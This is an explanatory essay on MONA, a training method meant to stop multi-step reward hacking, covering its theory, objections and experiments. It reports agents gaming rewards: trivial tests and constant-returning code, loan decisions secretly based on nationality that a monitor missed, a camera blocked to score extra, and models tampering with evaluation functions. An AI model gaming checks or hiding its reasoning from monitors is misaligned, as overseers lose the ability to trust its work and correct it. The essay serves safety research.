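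A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two three-step paths in which an agent that considers one step of reward ends up with 91 and an agent that considers two ends up with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this. The first path has the higher total after one step (1 versus −1), the lower total after two (−9 versus 9), and the higher total after all three (91 versus −91).

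For the same reason, nobody can prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. An agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to earn a high reward, and then be in a position to complete the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since outcomes that look good over the long term but are bad should be hard to reach by chance. This expectation is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that the agent probably won't carry out a long hack.

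### Choosing the horizon and the step

A designer can also settle for something between MONA and ordinary RL. In the M-step variant, training takes M steps of reward into account and then relies on approval. Counting from the current action, it maximizes the expected value of

rᴵ₁ + γ rᴵ₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹ rᴵ_M + rᴬ

where rᴬ is now the overseer's opinion of the agent's prospects at the end of those M steps. With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole episode it is ordinary RL. A discount makes later rewards fade gradually, whereas here nearby rewards keep most of their weight and those beyond the horizon have no direct influence.

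Rewards beyond the optimization horizon can still affect an action indirectly. With M = 2, training adjusts the first action for rewards one and two, and the second action for rewards two and three. The first action therefore adapts to a second action that is itself trained partly on reward three. Farquhar and colleagues describe the effects as hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of optimizing directly for the distant reward. The theorem covers only the one-step version.

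Making each step larger has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon. A step could be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Larger steps give the agent more freedom, but also more room to complete a hack within a single step. Each step should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. This may allow large steps for a weak agent, but a strongly superhuman agent could require very small ones, and nobody knows how small they would have to be.

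In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' forum post, a reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer. One team member suggested using steps of perhaps a hundred clicks or similar actions and letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step. This relaxes the rule against looking at consequences to avoid silly mistakes. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the overseer can approve going back at the next step. The agent might be somewhat inefficient but would still book the table.

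### Six ways to build the approval

Everything now depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing it, roughly in order of decreasing safety.

In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The agent then gains nothing from plans the overseer could not carry out, including many good ones. In the next version, the overseer assumes the agent will continue the task and predicts how useful the action will be to it. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one, so the agent can exceed the overseer's skill. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

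An overseer who finds prediction too hard could delegate it to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. But the overseer then has to trust others' understanding. Traders might notice that an agent has hidden forbidden information in its work, foresee that this will earn a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing about it. A forum commenter raised the same objection to markets, and the team agreed that individual people would no longer understand the agent's strategy.

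In the fourth method, instead of predicting the outcome, the overseer completes the task from the agent's action onwards, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward as the approval. This blocks hacks that the overseer would be very unlikely to complete, but the agent can still gain reward by steering the overseer into completing one unknowingly. The team also produced this failure in an experiment with a frozen model in place of the overseer. In the fifth method, the agent finishes the task in the simulator. This is close to running ordinary RL there, and protects only against hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. Finally, the overseer could let the agent finish the task in the real world, observe the rewards and make the same calculations as in ordinary RL. This would have the form of MONA but would be ordinary RL, with none of MONA's benefits.

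### Forerunners

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after long thought, instead of choosing actions for their effect on some goal. Farquhar and colleagues present the approval used in MONA as a formal version of this idea that can be tested experimentally. They also cite decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. It also uses signals other than the agent's own later reward to steer the agent's influence on the future, but Farquhar and colleagues consider its assumptions stronger and its implementations more conceptual.

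MONA differs from process supervision, though the two are easy to confuse. Scoring an agent's steps does not by itself make training myopic. If training still credits earlier actions for later rewards, the agent learns steps that look good and also set up a high final reward. A member of the team wrote in the forum discussion that separating process supervision from myopic training was a main purpose of the paper.

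MONA resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. When each rating covers a single reply, RLHF already optimizes human approval short-sightedly, and a rater may well consider where a reply will lead. The argument for MONA therefore partly explains why this form of RLHF is safer than training on the outcome of a whole task. Unlike this form of RLHF, MONA can add rewards from the environment, lets the designer vary the horizon, and forbids approval based on outcomes.

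### Objections

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) disputes that any of this buys much safety. For every approval function M(s, a), Ngo points out, there is a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. An agent that maximizes R over the long run makes exactly the choices that a myopic agent makes by maximizing M. Training on M can therefore favour an agent that thinks far ahead, just as training on R can. This is the mathematics of the ideal-approval theorem, used as a criticism.

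Rohin Shah, later the senior author on MONA, agreed at the time that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but argued that a small mistake in approval is less likely to encourage a catastrophe than a small mistake in a reward. The invented example supports this to some extent. A reward that matches the overseer's ranking of the tests exists, but nobody could write it down without first knowing the ranking.

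Ngo's other argument is harder to answer. To train a capable agent, the supervisor must predict what the agent will do later, and the prediction may itself be persuasive. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and may be persuaded by the propaganda. A supervisor who cannot predict in that much detail avoids this risk but cannot reward a plan that depends on such detail, like the design of a rocket.

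Farquhar and colleagues in effect accept the second outcome. Ngo's argument is about myopic agents that can compete with ordinary RL, and they expect theirs to earn less reward. Their example of what might be lost is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. But a baffling move that wins at Go is a good move, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward only roughly approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

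The agent can propose something people would not have thought of themselves and explain why it would work. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the hacks of the time were mostly detectable and did not justify the loss in performance. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead whoever approves its actions, since under the incentive theorem it still has an incentive to control that approval. It no longer has a reason to spend many steps preparing the overseer to approve something later. Letting the agent explain itself is the obvious way to get a cautious overseer to accept good but unfamiliar ideas, but this makes the remaining problem worse by giving the agent a chance to persuade.

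A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' forum post predicted that training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing. The team replied that a person is easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. It proposed having AI debaters argue over each step in front of a human, who should mark down any leap they cannot follow, even a correct one. Another reader suggested letting a weaker, trusted model act on a stronger model's advice, and training the weaker model on the outcomes. The team objected that the weaker model would learn to accept whatever advice earned the most reward, and would stop being a check on the stronger one.

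## What the MONA experiments found and how far they reach

Farquhar and colleagues published their experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Two of the three environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two-step episodes. The third is a small grid world with episodes of up to 50 steps. In the main experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning receive the same feedback and differ only in whether they use later rewards to train earlier actions.

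### Writing tests, then code

In the coding environment, the agent writes ten tests for a problem stated in English and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the same model scores each test, giving one point if the input is valid and the expected answer is correct, and 0.3 if only one of these holds. The program's score is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and evaluated on another 500, using tests the agent never saw. They ran each method ten times.

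After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and single letters. From about step 500, the ordinary RL agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant.

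The ordinary RL agent earned more training reward, and the MONA agent did better on the held-out tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

How the tests were scored limits what this result shows about approval. The scorer ignores coverage, so ten copies of one correct test get the same full marks as ten varied ones. The approval therefore gave the MONA agent no extra reward for thorough tests. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because the original model tended to and nothing in training discouraged it.

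The penalty for long code also makes the hack unusually attractive. A typical program loses between 0.2 and 1.0 to this penalty, which Farquhar and colleagues call small, while passing every test earns only 1. A correct program of 300 characters would score 0.4, whereas a 50-character program that returns a constant would score 0.9 if all ten tests expect that constant. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the penalty strengthened the behaviour in the sorting example, where leaving out the sorting saves eight characters. The penalty also discouraged the single-step hack of hard-coding the answer to each test, which the agent sometimes tried, because such programs were too long to be worthwhile.

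### Deciding loans under a monitor

The loan environment tests whether an agent will base decisions on something it is supposed to ignore, without a monitor noticing. The agent reads an invented loan application, summarizes the relevant facts, and then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the whole summary and penalizes any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality.

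Farquhar and colleagues built the data to make nationality tempting. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30 per cent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore predicts the label every time, and cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not, so the best average reward without using nationality is

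0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can reach 1.

In five runs of each method, the MONA agents ended near 0.4, while the ordinary RL agents came close to a perfect score. Yet the monitor detected almost nothing, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods.

To check whether nationality was the cause, Farquhar and colleagues swapped it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct label. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would see its reward fall from 1 to −1, and an agent that ignored it would stay at 0.4. The ordinary RL agents' reward dropped sharply, and the MONA agents' did not change. This is good evidence that the ordinary RL agents' decisions depended on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues believe the experiment is the first demonstration that standard RL can lead a language-model agent to hide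 its reasoning in this way.

### What caused the concealment

In one experiment, the team reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, and the ordinary RL agent still used nationality without mentioning it. This counts against the natural explanation that the penalty taught the agent to hide what it was doing.

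Openly mentioning nationality would have earned more reward in the first step and been at least as useful in the second, so training missed the better strategy. Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality, and RL can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries.

The accident makes the finding about monitors more worrying, because the concealment did not depend on the penalty. The paper advises against full-horizon RL for any system with a monitor in its reward, unless the developers can tolerate hidden reasoning, but removing the monitor from the reward would probably not have helped here. The accident also shows that the approval contributed little, since a score that is almost always zero gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. The MONA agent must have improved mainly by learning to make better decisions from its summaries.

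It is also unclear to what extent the loan hack is multi-step. To find out, the team had a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash make the loan decisions from the agents' summaries, and measured what percentage of the agents' reward was lost. The loss was roughly 50 per cent for MONA. For ordinary RL, it was small at first and rose to a similar level by the end of training.

Early in training, the ordinary RL agent's summaries would lead even an untrained reader to the rewarded decision. This hack needed little coordination between the two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a single-step hack. Only later did the agent learn to read its own summaries in a way the frozen model could not. MONA is not supposed to stop single-step hacks, but it prevented the early version too, because the reward for a slanted summary arrived one step later, with the decision. Whether MONA works therefore depends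 on when the reward arrives, which is slightly different from whether the hack needs several steps working together.

MONA's protection disappears if the agent receives the outcome reward immediately. In another version of the loan environment, the team let a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agent quickly learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. This confirms the rule that approval must not depend on outcomes. A designer could easily break that rule, because letting a separate model finish the task seems a reasonable way to judge a summary and removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later self.

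### Blocking the camera

The grid world, Camera Dropbox, tests longer plans. The 4×4 grid has two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and get almost twice the reward.

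The grid is small enough for the team to compute the best policy exactly for any optimization horizon. To construct the approval signal, they found the ideal policy under a corrected reward that subtracts 1 for a second box, then calculated how well that policy would do from each position. With this approval, the agent did the task as intended under MONA, which uses a horizon of one step. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

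The team then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less perceptive overseer. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizon without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon but hacked less than with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be less safe than none.

The researchers could easily choose a suitable horizon here because they could count the hacks, which an overseer who cannot recognize a hack could not do. The same difficulty affects a variant in which the agent needs up to three boxes to block the camera. The horizon could safely be longer when the agent needed more boxes, but Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice nobody will know how complicated the hack is, so the choice has to be conservative.

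They also trained neural networks in the grid with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, running each method ten times. In the data they released, ordinary RL ended with 91.5 per cent hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0 per cent hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour.

Another test applied MONA to a network that always hacked. MONA trained the hacking away in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. It could not have done so if it worked only by keeping the agent from discovering a hack, so this is the clearest evidence that MONA changes the incentive itself, as the theory predicts.

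### Environments built to be hacked

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments so that ordinary RL would lead to reward hacking. In their forum post, they describe jumping "through a lot of hoops" to make the hacking appear and be easy to see. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show how often multi-step hacking arises elsewhere or how much MONA would reduce performance on a task where it doesn't arise.

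Ordinary RL did not produce a stable hack in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could pay more than the other in exactly half of the auctions. The team expected ordinary RL to teach them to collude by taking turns to win for a penny. The agents tried several ways of colluding and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore could not show whether MONA helps. The team attributes the lack of stable collusion to the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

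The coding result also depends on an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Without the prompt, Gemini could not improve because it had already been trained so heavily on similar problems. In that case, the agent trained with ordinary RL still learned to hack and the MONA agent did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the prompt probably affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. In the forum discussion, the team said it would bet on the same result with a strong model that had not yet been trained heavily on code.

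One reader asked whether MONA does better than letting the overseer choose each action. The team pointed out that the agents improved on the true objective during training, so they ended up better than the frozen model they started from. This answer is fair for the loan experiment but, as the team admitted, weaker for the code experiment, because only the agent, not the overseer, had been told to program badly. Some of the improvement also came from feedback that no AI overseer supplied, such as whether the program passed its tests. The team did not report a direct comparison, which would settle the question.

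Outsiders can check the grid world experiment most easily because its code is public. The language-model training involves proprietary details that Google DeepMind has not disclosed. When a reader asked for the loan data, the team said it could not release them, but the paper now explains how to generate the data.

Another reader wanted to see MONA tested on tasks that nobody had selected for being hackable. The team replied that it had tried more realistic settings at the start, but had struggled to get any multi-step RL to work on language models. It expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on. The published experiments therefore don't test MONA on the long tasks it was designed for, or with a person giving the approval.

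### Approval that has to be learned

Only one follow-up bears directly on these gaps, and it is small. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with an estimate. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded episodes, one to predict how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

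An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence of safety. Heath makes this point too. The best run also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. Heath also confirms the original contrast between ordinary RL and MONA, but from the data the team released, which is weaker evidence than a full replication.

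Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues that reverses MONA's rule by giving the overseer more information about outcomes. To reduce flattery, it shows raters a simulation of what an answer leads to. This addresses a gap in MONA, since flattery takes only one step. But it also ties approval to outcomes, and the loan experiment with the frozen model shows how that can go wrong.

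### Whether current systems need it

In early 2025, the team advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA. One member wrote in the forum discussion that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. By 2026, that no longer described the most capable agents well.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tool-use tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman also compared two related models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, which had further RL training, in 13.9 per cent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models,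 and warns against using such rates to conclude that larger models hack more.

These results weaken the team's premise that hacking is rare, but they do not yet make a case for MONA. Tampering with an evaluation function can be a single action, which MONA would not prevent if the overseer approved of it. Even a multi-step task can be hacked in one step, and the benchmark's rates do not separate single-step hacks from multi-step ones. Thaman also found an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning in 72 per cent of the hacking episodes. A monitor that reads this reasoning has a good chance of catching those episodes, so the advice to try monitoring first still holds for them, but it is less useful for the remaining 28 per cent. Measurement is also a problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which tests for reward hacking in difficult command-line and coding tasks, criticizes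 existing evaluations for often relying on a language model to inspect an agent's reasoning afterwards.

Shah has become more open to using MONA. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was "quite plausible" that developers should use it now, to the extent that multi-step reward hacking becomes a big problem. He added that RL over long multi-step tasks had only really begun that year and that it was unclear how serious the hacking was. Play Podcasts lists the episode under 2 June 2026, but Shah's remarks about recent models suggest he recorded it around the end of 2025.

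He also guessed that MONA might make current models more capable. In ordinary RL, when a reward arrives at the end, it is hard to tell which of many actions earned it. An overseer who judges each step can say, for example, that the tests were excellent but the program should have used a different library, so the agent may learn more from each attempt. This would require much more human input. Shah called the idea speculation, and the experiments do not test it. They also give some reason to doubt it, since the approval in both language environments was automatic and easy to produce, and the agents learned little from it about planning ahead.

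In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar call MONA an "alternative strategy" within amplified oversight. Most of the team's effort in that area goes into debate between AI systems, which aims to make the overseer stronger. The summary emphasizes production but doesn't mention any production use of MONA, and none appears to be documented elsewhere.
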